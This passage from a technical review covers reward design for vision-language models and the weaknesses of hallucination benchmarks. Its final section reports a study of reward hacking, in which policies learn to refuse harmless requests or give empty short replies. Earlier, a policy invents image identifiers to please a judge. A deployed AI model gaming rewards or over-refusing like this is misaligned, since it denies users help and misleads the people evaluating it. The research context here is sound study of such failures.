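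R = 0.65 + 0.35 · F1 if the answer is correct

R = 0.3 · 0.35 · F1 if the answer is wrong

Barrios and Jin argue that an additive reward lets a model collect points by guessing correctly and leaving out its reasoning, and that their reward prevents this. The formula doesn't quite do so:

| Output | Sum with the same weights | Causal Process Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step matches | 1.00 | 1.00 |
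| Correct answer, no step matches | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer, every step matches | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Wrong answer, no step matches | 0 | 0 |

A lucky guess earns 0.65 under either rule, and good reasoning adds the same 0.35. The only change is that good reasoning earns less when the answer is wrong. This discourages a policy from writing plausible steps without regard for the answer, but the paper describes the opposite problem, correct answers without good reasoning. Because wrong answers keep 30% of the reasoning credit, GRPO can still distinguish better reasoning from worse on a question the policy always gets wrong, which it could not do under a strict product.

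Their comparison of rewards used Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Reward | Accuracy | Match F1 | Share of reference steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.9% | 0.480 | 34.7% |
| Correct answers only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 30.8% |
| Sum of format, accuracy and reasoning | 44.9% | 0.426 | 28.4% |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.4% | 0.633 | 48.9% |
| Causal Process Reward after a warm-up on answers | 47.5% | 0.633 | 49.3% |

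The large difference in reasoning scores is hard to credit to multiplication because the runs differed in other ways. The additive reward standardised the step score over the batch, while the Causal Process Reward used the raw score and was paired with PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the gradients for accuracy and reasoning. Barrios and Jin describe using PCGrad only with their own method. Training with the additive reward broke down numerically by step 1,500, while training with the Causal Process Reward ran to step 2,800. The published settings list weights of 2.0 each for format, accuracy and reasoning in addition to the 0.65 and 0.35. If the code adds those terms to the total, correctness counts even more than it does in the formula.

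The warm-up version first trained on answers and format alone, then added the reasoning reward, starting with questions that need fewer reasoning steps. Its accuracy was 6.1 points higher than that of the Causal Process Reward without a warm-up, though it had 1,400 more training steps. The same procedure raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy from 37.6% to 45.8% and its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833. That model also went from fewer than four reasoning steps per answer to more than nine.

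A higher step score does not guarantee more accurate steps. During training, the reward counted words shared with reference steps, which four models had written after being given the correct answer. Barrios and Jin did not put these steps through the automatic validation and human review they used for the benchmark. In one of their examples, the untrained model correctly calculated the area of a rectangle around a circle as 200. The trained model named the right operations but left out the numbers and answered 100.

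The evaluation metric matches steps more carefully, by comparing their meanings with a text encoder, but it is lenient. A human annotator rejected 16 of the 53 step pairs that it would have counted as matches. The sample deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

### Gating on a precondition

A gate is the strictest form of multiplication, because an answer that fails a test gets zero whatever its other scores. The last column of the four-answer table applies a gate to grounding. The answer with the invention gets 0, and the others keep their preference score minus the length penalty. The answer with the invention now scores below both correct descriptions but still above the evasive answer, which has −1.2. The gate does not discourage the invention, because the GRPO advantage of the answer containing it is slightly positive, at +0.03.

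This happens because preference scores have no fixed zero. Adding 2 points to every preference score would leave the reward model just as accurate, but the evasive answer would get 0.8 and the invention would come last. Subtracting 2 points would make all three permitted answers negative and put the invention first.

A developer can fix this by passing the preference score through σ before applying the gate. The short, medium and evasive answers then score 0.55, 0.63 and 0.23 after the length penalty, all above the 0 given to a failed answer. Setting the reward for a failed answer below the lowest score in its group would also work.

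Gates have other drawbacks. An answer with one invented object gets the same reward as one with ten, and if every answer in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Verifier errors also do more damage, because one wrong verdict can remove a correct caption's entire reward.

A rule for format is a safer gate, because a program can check it almost without error. Yu, Guang and colleagues (2026), in *VIG-RL*, train Qwen3-VL to search for text and photographs and insert the photographs at suitable places in a written answer. This differs from describing a given image, but the reward is a clear example of a gate:

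R = format · (text quality + image precision + search recall)

The format term is 1 if the policy's reasoning and tool calls follow the required syntax, and 0 otherwise. A judging model rates the text from 0 to 1. Image precision is the share of inserted images that belong in the reference answer, and search recall is the share of the reference images that the policy found while searching. None of the terms can be negative, so an answer that fails the gate never scores higher than one that passes it.

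Yu and colleagues trained the 8B model with several rewards inside the gate. The table gives the results for questions about scientific papers, which were in the training data, and about manuals, which were not. Image F1 measures whether the answer contains the right images, and GPT-4o rates the answer's overall quality.

| Terms inside the gate | Papers, image F1 | Papers, quality | Manuals, image F1 | Manuals, quality |
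|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.1 | 36.1 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Judge of the whole answer | 0.0 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| Text judge, image precision | 77.6 | 67.6 | 34.9 | 42.2 |
| Text judge, image recall, search recall | 70.7 | 50.2 | 36.4 | 32.8 |
| Judge of the whole answer, image precision, search recall | 70.4 | 68.0 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| Text judge, image precision, search recall | 84.2 | 81.7 | 44.3 | 48.1 |

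In the best version of the reward, each term has a separate purpose. Search recall rewards collecting the right images, precision penalizes inserting the wrong ones, and the judge is given only the text. Results got worse when the judge was also given the images. Image quality then entered the reward twice, once through a count that is hard to exploit and once through the judge's score, which is easier to exploit. When the judge's score was the only term, the policy wrote fluent text but made up the image identifiers.

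Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Based on the retrieval figures, the test set for scientific papers appears to contain only about 41 questions, so the rise in search recall from 87.8% to 92.7% would amount to two questions. The comparisons do not test the gate itself, since every trained version includes it. PEARL's gate, which requires a model to pass a perception checklist before its reasoning can earn credit, is more relevant to visual grounding.

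### Weights chosen for each question

Fixed weights treat all questions alike, although an error in counting matters more for "How many people are on the ferry?" than for "What is the mood of this picture?" Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained a reward model, VL-MDR, to choose the weights itself. It works with 21 dimensions, including object location, counting, emotion, geometry and privacy. For each question it selects the three most relevant ones, gives them weights that add up to 1, and scores the answer on each:

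R = Σ α_k · σ(s_k), summed over the three selected dimensions

Here α_k is the weight of dimension k and s_k is the answer's raw score on it. For the ferry question, the weights might be 0.6 for counting, 0.3 for location and 0.1 for attributes. An answer that scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 on these gets 0.47, whereas equal weights would give it 0.63. The weights depend only on the image and question, so a policy can't change them through its answer. Because σ keeps every score between 0 and 1, no dimension can dominate just because its raw scores are on a larger scale.

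The training data came from seven existing preference datasets. Three large models labelled the relevant dimensions and compared the answers. Chen and colleagues kept the 321,000 of 414,000 pairs on which the models agreed with each other and with the original label.

To find out which parts of the design help, they trained smaller versions on 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy over all pairs | Average over three categories |
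|---|---|---|
| One score | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| 7 broad dimensions, with selection | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| 21 dimensions, no separate training on each | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| 21 dimensions, no selection | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| 21 dimensions, with selection | 70.8% | 70.0% |

Splitting the score into dimensions brought most of the improvement. Choosing dimensions for each question added only about one point, or 13 of the 1,250 problems. Selecting three dimensions worked better than selecting more, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant dimensions.

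Selection also has a risk, because a dimension outside the top three doesn't affect the reward. If a question about cooking gets a dangerous answer, the dimension for harmful content may have no weight. This might help explain why VL-MDR ranked only 51.2% of the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench correctly, about the same as guessing, while InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward ranked 89.9% correctly. Hallucination isn't one of the 21 dimensions, so the reward model has to detect an invented object through a related dimension such as location or attributes.

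The results for hallucination give little reason to prefer this design. Skywork-VL-Reward, which produces a single score, ranked 79.8% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench correctly, compared with 75.2% for VL-MDR. Chen and colleagues also used each reward model to build DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and both sets of pairs raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 3.2 to 4.2. The researchers suggest that scoring by dimension filters out hallucinations that a single score might miss, but the equal MMHal-Bench scores don't support this. The dimensions still help show why an answer scored badly.

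### Weights that change during training

A developer can also change the weights as training proceeds. The warm-up in the CRYSTAL experiments is a simple case, with no weight on reasoning at first. HAIT, a method for reducing hallucination in captions, shifts the weights of four signals between its first and second stages:

| Signal | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.05 | 0 |
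| Penalty for hallucinated objects | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial comparison with reference captions | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Rating by a small language model | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first stage is meant to establish basic visual grounding, and the second to correct finer errors. The adversarial signal compares the policy's caption with a human-written reference after removing the wording they share. The language model rates each caption from 1 to 5 using the references but not the image.

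HAIT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE's hardest questions from 82.3% to 86.7%. Recall hardly changed, so the improvement came from fewer false claims that an object was present. These figures compare the original model with the full method, which includes supervised fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of the changing weights. During the first stage, the object signal alone reduced CHAIR scores faster than the mixture did.

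One published caption shows a side effect of rewarding similarity to references. In the reference caption, a toy shopping cart contains "precisely five ripe bananas". The trained model wrote "precisely several ripe bananas", which imitates the precise style but omits the count.

### How often anyone tests the weights

Barrios and Jin are the only ones among these four 2026 papers who compare several settings of the weights. They tried six on 4,546 held-out questions:

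| Weight on the answer | Weight on the steps | Accuracy | Match F1 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 81.8% | 0.676 | Growing |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 82.6% | 0.731 | Stable |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 82.7% | 0.728 | Stable |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 79.4% | 0.730 | Growing |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 78.5% | 0.736 | Growing |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 74.8% | 0.721 | Growing |

They call weights of 0.65 and 0.35 the optimal balance, but the row above is practically as good. Raising the weight on the steps above 0.30 barely improved the reasoning score and made the answers less accurate, so a higher weight would have done little to fix a disappointing reasoning score.

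Zhang and colleagues explain why they normalise the two parts of their reward, but not why they give grounding a weight of 0.5. They test the reward only with and without the grounding term. Yu and colleagues test which terms to include but always weight them equally. Chen and colleagues let the reward model learn the weights and vary the number of dimensions it selects. In earlier work, Jing and Du did not report the weights for FGAIF's three error types, and *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* omits the size of its largest length penalty. Wang and colleagues, however, did try several weights for the term in PAPO that rewards dependence on the image.

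Varying a term's weight is more informative than removing the term, which shows its effect only at the weight it had. For instance, the grounding term for points had no clear effect at 0.5, but it might have helped at 0.2 or 1.0. Comparing two rules at one setting each has the same weakness, because the rule that scores higher may just have had weights that happened to suit it better.

### What developers of larger models disclose

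Technical reports on larger training efforts describe mixing rewards across prompts, so that a single answer usually gets one kind of reward instead of a sum of several. In its 2025 report on MiMo-VL, a 7B model, Xiaomi calls its method mixed on-policy reinforcement learning. The training combines tasks that have checkable answers, such as visual reasoning, counting and localisation, with open questions scored by learned reward models. A router sends each answer to the reward function for its type of task, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

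Using a separate reward for each type of prompt avoids having to compare a preference score with a grounding score, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. The number of prompts of each type then largely determines how much each reward influences training, as weights do in a sum. But an open description gets no separate check against the image. If the reward model for open questions fails to penalize a description that mentions a nonexistent ferry, the reward for counting tasks can't correct that answer, although practice at counting may make the policy more careful in general.

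Xiaomi also found it hard to improve all the tasks together. Reasoning tasks pushed the model towards longer answers, while localisation and counting favoured shorter ones. A router can't remove this conflict, because every task updates the same model.

ByteDance's 2025 report on Seed1.5-VL describes a similar division, with a learned reward model for open questions and verifiers for questions with a checkable answer. In its 2025 report on GLM-4.5V, Zhipu AI describes separate reward systems for different domains and warns that a weak verifier in one domain can destabilise training in all of them. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team combined rules with models that judge how well an answer follows instructions and matches human preferences. These reports describe the kinds of reward in more detail than their proportions, so an outside researcher could not use them to rebuild the mixtures or work out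 how much any one reward contributed to visual grounding.

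## How gains are measured, and why the numbers disagree

The size of a gain can depend more on the benchmark than on the training. Yu and colleagues compared RLHF-V with LLaVA-1.5 on three measures:

| Measure (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object, counted automatically | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| 146 mixed answers: any hallucination, marked by people | 61.0% | 55.5% |
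| 96 MMHal-Bench answers: any hallucination, marked by people | 52.1% | 52.1% |

On Object HalBench, RLHF-V looks almost four times as reliable as LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, people found hallucinations in exactly as many of its answers.

The 146 mixed answers consist of 96 answers to MMHal-Bench questions and 50 detailed descriptions from Object HalBench. If the 96 are the same answers as in the last row, people found a hallucination in 31 of RLHF-V's 50 descriptions (62%) and 39 of LLaVA-1.5's (78%). Both rates are far above the automatic rates for the same kind of description. Much of the gap is probably because Object HalBench counts only invented objects of common types, while people also marked wrong positions, numbers and other details.

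### POPE and the share of "yes" answers

The usual version of POPE takes 500 images from COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators labelled 80 types of object. Each image has six yes/no questions, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* describes three ways to choose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any absent object.
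- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen without one. Earlier sections called these the hardest questions.

Each method gives a set of 3,000 questions, and the questions about present objects are the same in all three. The main score is F1:

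precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions about present objects

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is much higher for a model that always answers "yes" than for one that always answers "no". Always answering "yes" scores 66.7, the same score the early model MultiModal-GPT got on the popular and adversarial sets. Always answering "no" scores zero, even though the model never claims that an absent object is present. Because half the correct answers are "yes", a share of "yes" answers far from 50% shows a bias that F1 can hide.

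"Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models", which introduced POPE, argues that POPE is more stable than CHAIR when the prompt is reworded. Across different wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a mean of 67.4 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Across different wordings of the caption request, its per-object hallucination rate on CHAIR had a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 3.2. But LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of POPE's questions, so its F1 had to stay close to 66.7, the score for always answering "yes", whatever the wording. A model that used the image would have provided a better test of POPE's stability.

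Papers also use the name "POPE" for tests of different sizes. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results on the 3,000 popular questions, while *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions from three datasets.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check the labels for all 500 COCO images and agree on corrections:

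| POPE's label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many papers report gains of a point or two on POPE, but about 5.5% of its labels are wrong and another 9% are debatable. The original annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and missed people in the background. The debatable cases include a teddy bear, which some annotators counted as a bear.

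These errors favour models that tend to answer "yes". If the scooter is labelled a motorcycle, a model gets credit for a false "yes" and loses it for a correct "no". Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first place to tenth in average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. LLaVA-RLHF's F1 on POPE fell while its MMHal-Bench score rose, and some of the extra "no" answers that lowered its F1 may therefore have been correct.

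Label errors matter even more for a model that rarely makes mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method that answers some questions after a single view of the image and examines the image further for others. On POPE, 234 of the single-view answers appeared wrong. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of those were correct and 41 were removed as ambiguous, which leaves 56 clear errors.

Even with correct labels, the questions are easy for many models, which answer more than 90% of both kinds correctly. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend additional tests such as DASH-B, which has the same format but asks about absent objects that are harder to rule out.

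### CHAIR and the length of a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR with two formulas:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

A program matches the words of a caption to COCO's 80 object types, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as "person"). It then looks for each object in both the annotators' outlines and the human-written captions. Both are necessary because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, for example, so a check against the outlines alone would treat a real coffee table as invented. Objects outside the 80 types, such as the invented fireworks over the Sydney Opera House, do not affect the score, and neither do wrong colours or positions.

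Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has ten labelled objects and no refrigerator. These two captions show how CHAIR treats length:

| Caption | Objects named | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Labelled objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A kitchen with an oven and a sink." | 2, all correct | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| "A kitchen with an oven, a sink, a microwave, a chair, a bottle, a bowl, a cup and a refrigerator." | 8, one invented | 12.5% | 100% | 70% |

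The longer caption correctly names seven objects instead of two, but scores worse on both formulas. CHAIR_s would depend on length even if a model were equally reliable about every object. If each named object has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 10% of captions that name two objects contain an invented one, compared with 34% of those that name eight. A reward that shortens captions can therefore lower CHAIR_s without making any claim more reliable.

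Small changes in the prompt have large effects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* compares a request for "a short caption" with one for "a brief description":

| Model | Short caption: average length | Short caption: CHAIR_s | Brief description: average length | Brief description: CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
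| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

InstructBLIP's hallucination rates are very low because its captions are very short. The other models hallucinated two to three times as often when the prompt led them to write more.

Papers also differ in their settings. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) has the same limit and uses 500 random COCO images. It tests both greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts. The decoding method alone can change the result. For one model, Rohrbach and colleagues found inventions in 10.8% of captions with greedy decoding and 12.2% with beam search.

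Their paper also contains an early example of reinforcement learning that improved one score and worsened another. The reward was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human-written ones. For the captioning model TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Object HalBench

Object HalBench applies the idea behind CHAIR to detailed descriptions. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, a model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from the descriptions. Varying the prompts makes the result less dependent on one wording, but the extraction depends on ChatGPT, which can change.

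The Object HalBench rate per response also has a different denominator from CHAIR_s, because it excludes responses that mention no COCO object. Suppose 100 of 300 responses are too vague to mention one, and 40 of the other 200 mention an object that isn't in the image. CHAIR_s would be 13%, while the Object HalBench rate would be 20%. Excluding the vague responses makes vagueness less of an advantage, but a response that names only one obvious object still counts as a success.

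The result can be misleading, as it is for the model LRV. Its developers limited the length of its answers, and it invented objects in 32.3% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5. But when people judged the 146 mixed answers, they found hallucinations in 82.9% of LRV's, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, and in 61.0% of LLaVA-1.5's.

### AMBER: hallucination together with coverage

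*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that also measures what a description leaves out. It has 1,004 images with labels for 337 types of object, and the prompt is "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns and compares them with the labels to calculate coverage (the share of labelled objects mentioned) and the hallucination rate (the share of descriptions with at least one invented object). AMBER's version of CHAIR isn't interchangeable with the original CHAIR_i. AMBER calculates the share of invented objects in each description and then averages those shares, while CHAIR_i pools the objects from every caption before dividing. For the two kitchen captions, pooling gives one error in ten objects, or 10%, while averaging gives 6.25% because the short caption has as much weight as the long one.

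Qwen-VL invented something in fewer of its descriptions than GPT-4V did (23.6%, compared with 30.7%). But GPT-4V covered more of the labelled objects (67.1%, compared with 49.4%), and a smaller share of the objects it named were invented (4.6%, compared with 5.5%). When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points, coverage and hallucination both rose with length. Invented objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts, so shortening descriptions can lower both the share of descriptions that contain an invention and the share of named objects that are invented.

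AMBER's program can count the colour orange as a fruit, or the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. The overall AMBER score combines CHAIR with the F1 from 14,216 yes/no questions but leaves out coverage, so a model can raise its score by describing less of the image.

That F1 also differs from POPE's, because AMBER calculates precision and recall for the answer "no". This may partly explain a large disagreement about LLaVA-1.5 on attribute questions. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 64.6, while *HaloProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting invented objects, reports 78.5. Wang and colleagues' figures imply an F1 of about 77 when it is calculated for "yes". The precision and recall would still differ from those in *HaloProbe*, so the model's answers probably differed too.

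### MMHal-Bench and its judge

MMHal-Bench has 12 questions in each of eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. Its grading scale ranks every answer without a hallucination above every answer with one, so short or evasive answers can score well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench.

The original judge, GPT-4, received only text: the question, the model's answer, a human-written answer and the names of objects in the image. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether answers by LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B contained a hallucination. But GPT-4 rated 84% of LLaVA-13B's answers as containing one, so a judge that flagged every answer would also have agreed with people most of the time. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations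 from such incomplete information about the images, and had people do it instead.

The judging model has also changed over time. Lim and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 and counted any score below 3 as a hallucination. In their work on text-only shortcuts, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and showed it the image. A judge given the image may catch errors that a text-only judge misses and accept true details that the written reference leaves out. Scores from the two procedures therefore should not appear in the same ranking.

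### HallusionBench: the same question about an edited image

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, test whether an answer changes when the image does. They collected 165 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and had people make 181 edited versions that change the correct answers. The benchmark has 1,129 yes/no questions and three kinds of accuracy:

- **All accuracy:** the share of single questions answered correctly.
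- **Figure accuracy:** the share of images for which every answer is correct.
- **Question-pair accuracy:** the share of questions answered correctly for every version of the image.

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both versions of a chart. If the correct answers differ, it gets half the individual questions right but no pairs. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a question-pair accuracy of 31.4%, and every other model scored below 16%. Random guessing would get 25% of questions with two versions right, so scores below 16% suggest that many models were repeating an answer regardless of the image.

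*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports "all accuracy", which is much less sensitive to this habit. GPT-4 judges whether each answer is correct. Its verdicts varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Guan and colleagues averaged three runs.

### Small test sets

A model's score would change if the benchmark used different images or questions of the same kind. The following margins are calculated here for typical scores, on the assumption that the items are independent:

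| Benchmark | Items | Typical rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one set | 3,000 questions | 88% accuracy | ±1.2 points |
| HallusionBench | 1,129 questions | 50% accuracy | ±2.9 points |
| AMBER descriptions | 1,004 images | 35% with a hallucination | ±3.0 points |
| Object HalBench | 300 images | 50% with an invention | ±5.7 points |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 questions | 55% with a hallucination | ±10 points |

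POPE has six questions about each image, and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong, so POPE's true margin of error is probably larger. Comparing two models on the same items can be more precise than these figures suggest, because difficult images affect both. But the margins also leave out variation between training runs. The same model trained twice with different random seeds would not get identical scores. A fall of three points on MMHal-Bench, which is three answers, is therefore weak evidence that a reward works.

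### Training images and test images

POPE, Object HalBench and the usual version of CHAIR all take their images from COCO, which has also supplied much of the data for training vision-language models. A model can learn which objects COCO annotators label and how often they occur together, even if it never sees a test image in training. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem in AMBER by using photographs from COCO's test set, which has no public labels, and from the website Unsplash. Sun and colleagues took the images for MMHal-Bench from the validation and test sets of another collection, OpenImages, and wrote new questions.

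Training data can also match the format of a test. LLaVA's F1 on POPE rose from 76.0 to 82.0 when Sun and colleagues added only the yes/no questions from VQA-v2 to its fine-tuning data. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* uses about 160,000 training questions about COCO images, written in POPE's own format, and treats higher accuracy on POPE as evidence of fewer hallucinations. The model may recognise COCO's 80 types of object better, but that doesn't show that it invents less when it describes pictures from other sources.

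### Percentages of percentages

A relative reduction sounds larger than the same change in percentage points. The results for RLHF-V and Muffin, the model it started from, show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | 50.5% | 12.2% | 38.3 | 75.8% |
| Mixed answers with an object error, marked by people | 33.6% | 21.9% | 11.7 | 34.8% |
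| Mixed answers with any hallucination, marked by people | 74.7% | 55.5% | 19.2 | 25.7% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with any hallucination, marked by people | 68.8% | 52.1% | 16.7 | 24.3% |

All four relative figures measure the effect of the same training. The abstract reports the 34.8% reduction, but more than half of the mixed answers still contained a hallucination after training. The relative reduction is larger for object errors than for hallucinations of any kind, but the reduction in percentage points is smaller. Readers need the starting rate to interpret either figure.

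### One model, several scores

Papers often test the same released models, so their results for those models should agree. The table compares some of these results. One of its sources, *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), presents a method in which a model learns from its own consistency. The paper also lists older models for comparison.

| Model and benchmark | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
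| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER: hallucination rate, coverage | Wang and colleagues, *AMBER* | 36.4%, 51.0% |
| | The RoVRM paper | 37.1%, 50.3% |
| | The mDPO paper | 34.7%, 51.8% |
| | Lim and colleagues (rate only) | 32.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench: rate per response | Yu and colleagues | 46.3% |
| | The NaPO paper | 53.6% (7B), 53.3% (13B) |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B on MMHal-Bench: score, hallucination rate | Sun and colleagues | 2.53, 57% |
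| | *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* | 2.02, 62.5% |
| | Yu and colleagues, with human judges | 65.6% |
| RLHF-V on MMHal-Bench: score, hallucination rate | *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* | 2.45, 51.0% |
| | Yu and colleagues, with human judges | 52.1% |
| RLHF-V on Object HalBench: rate per response | Yu and colleagues | 12.2% |
| | *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* | 12.2% |

The AMBER rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ by up to 4.6 points between papers. The benchmark uses a fixed set of images and a program does the scoring, so either the descriptions differed, perhaps because of random sampling or length limits, or the papers used different versions of the scoring software. Silkie's improvement over Qwen-VL-Chat on AMBER was 2.6 points, and a new method could appear to achieve a gain of that size just by using another paper's baseline.

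Model size doesn't explain the gap on Object HalBench, because the NaPO paper gives nearly the same rate for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The gap might come from the sample of 300 images, the decoding settings, or the version of ChatGPT that extracts the objects.

LLaVA-RLHF-13B is slightly ahead of RLHF-V on MMHal-Bench by its developers' score, but 0.43 points behind by the score in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*. The lower score might come from a newer version of GPT-4 grading more strictly, but the 7B model's score hardly changed between its own paper (2.05) and the re-test by Lim and colleagues (2.06). The papers may also have run the 13B model differently.

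Agreement between papers can also be misleading. The two papers' Object HalBench results match to the decimal for RLHF-V and for LLaVA-RLHF. The later paper probably copied the figures from the earlier one, in which case each matching pair counts as one measurement.

### Newer checks

Some recent evaluations address these weaknesses. *SARGO* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning method, reports a model's hallucination rates on Object HalBench and AMBER together with how many of the labelled objects it mentions. It also uses THRONE, a benchmark in which three sizes of the language model FLAN-T5 each answer three questions about whether a description says an object is present. Using nine votes makes the result less dependent on a single judge or wording, but the labels still cover only COCO's 80 object types. The paper also uses GPT-4o mini to check descriptions sentence by sentence against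 the more detailed labels of another dataset, Visual Genome.

*HalDec-Bench* (2025) tests models that detect hallucinations in captions, which a developer might use as verifiers. The paper also rechecks its own labels for 539 sentences about 100 images and judges 97% of the labels correct. This check was not independent, but the estimate indicates how small a difference between detectors the benchmark can measure. POPE had no comparable estimate in general use until RePOPE appeared, two years after POPE's release.

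### What a comparable report would include

To show that a composite reward reduces hallucination, a paper would need to report average answer length before and after training, and coverage alongside every hallucination rate. If both hold steady, the model has not improved simply by saying less. For POPE, preferably scored with RePOPE's labels, the share of "yes" answers would help show whether the model improved simply by answering "no" more often.

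The paper would also give the exact version of any judging model, the prompt, the decoding method and the length limit. It would report a score from rerunning the original model under the same conditions instead of a copied score. Averages over several training runs, with their spread, would show whether a difference of a few answers is more than chance.

Finally, the comparison needs a baseline trained on the same data without the new reward term. Half of RLHF-V's improvement came from fine-tuning on VQA-v2, and without such a baseline, readers would have attributed that half to its preference training.

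## What controlled comparisons of rewards show

Many of the results so far compare an original model with a complete method, so the data, the amount of training and the reward all change together. A controlled comparison changes only the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2B to 32B parameters, with several rewards each, and measured how often the policy exploited the rewards.

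### Three rewards for the same task

Yao and colleagues' main task was Safety VQA, in which the model receives an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They fine-tuned each model on 2,439 examples, trained it with GRPO on 649 prompts, and tested it on 320 others, 239 harmless and 81 risky.

The simplest reward, outcome-only, checks whether the answer contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. The policy isn't given the risk label, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever its estimate of the chance of risk is above one third. Because 36% of the training prompts were risky, a policy that refused everything would score higher than one that answered everything.

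This reward also doesn't measure the content of an answer. On a harmless request, any reply without a refusal phrase receives 1.5 points, and each word subtracts 0.01. With a small bonus for exceeding five words, a six-word reply that says nothing useful scores 1.54, while a helpful 150-word answer scores 0.10.

The second reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds

3 · √coverage

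where coverage is the share of the words in a reference answer that also appear in the policy's answer. The third adds visual evidence. A larger Qwen model wrote a list of the things visible in each training image, about 19 per image, and the reward adds

0.75 · √(share of the list mentioned) − 1.6 · (share of content words in neither the list nor the reference)

### How they measured hacking

The hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that a judging model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classifies as reward hacking. The judge is given the image, the request, the risk label and the reference answer. Its instructions list generic or irrelevant answers, unnecessary refusals, short stock refusals, answers too cautious to be useful, and answers written to look safe rather than to be correct. The instructions do not list invented visual details, so the hacking rate does not measure hallucination,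 and a helpful answer that mentions a nonexistent ferry could pass.

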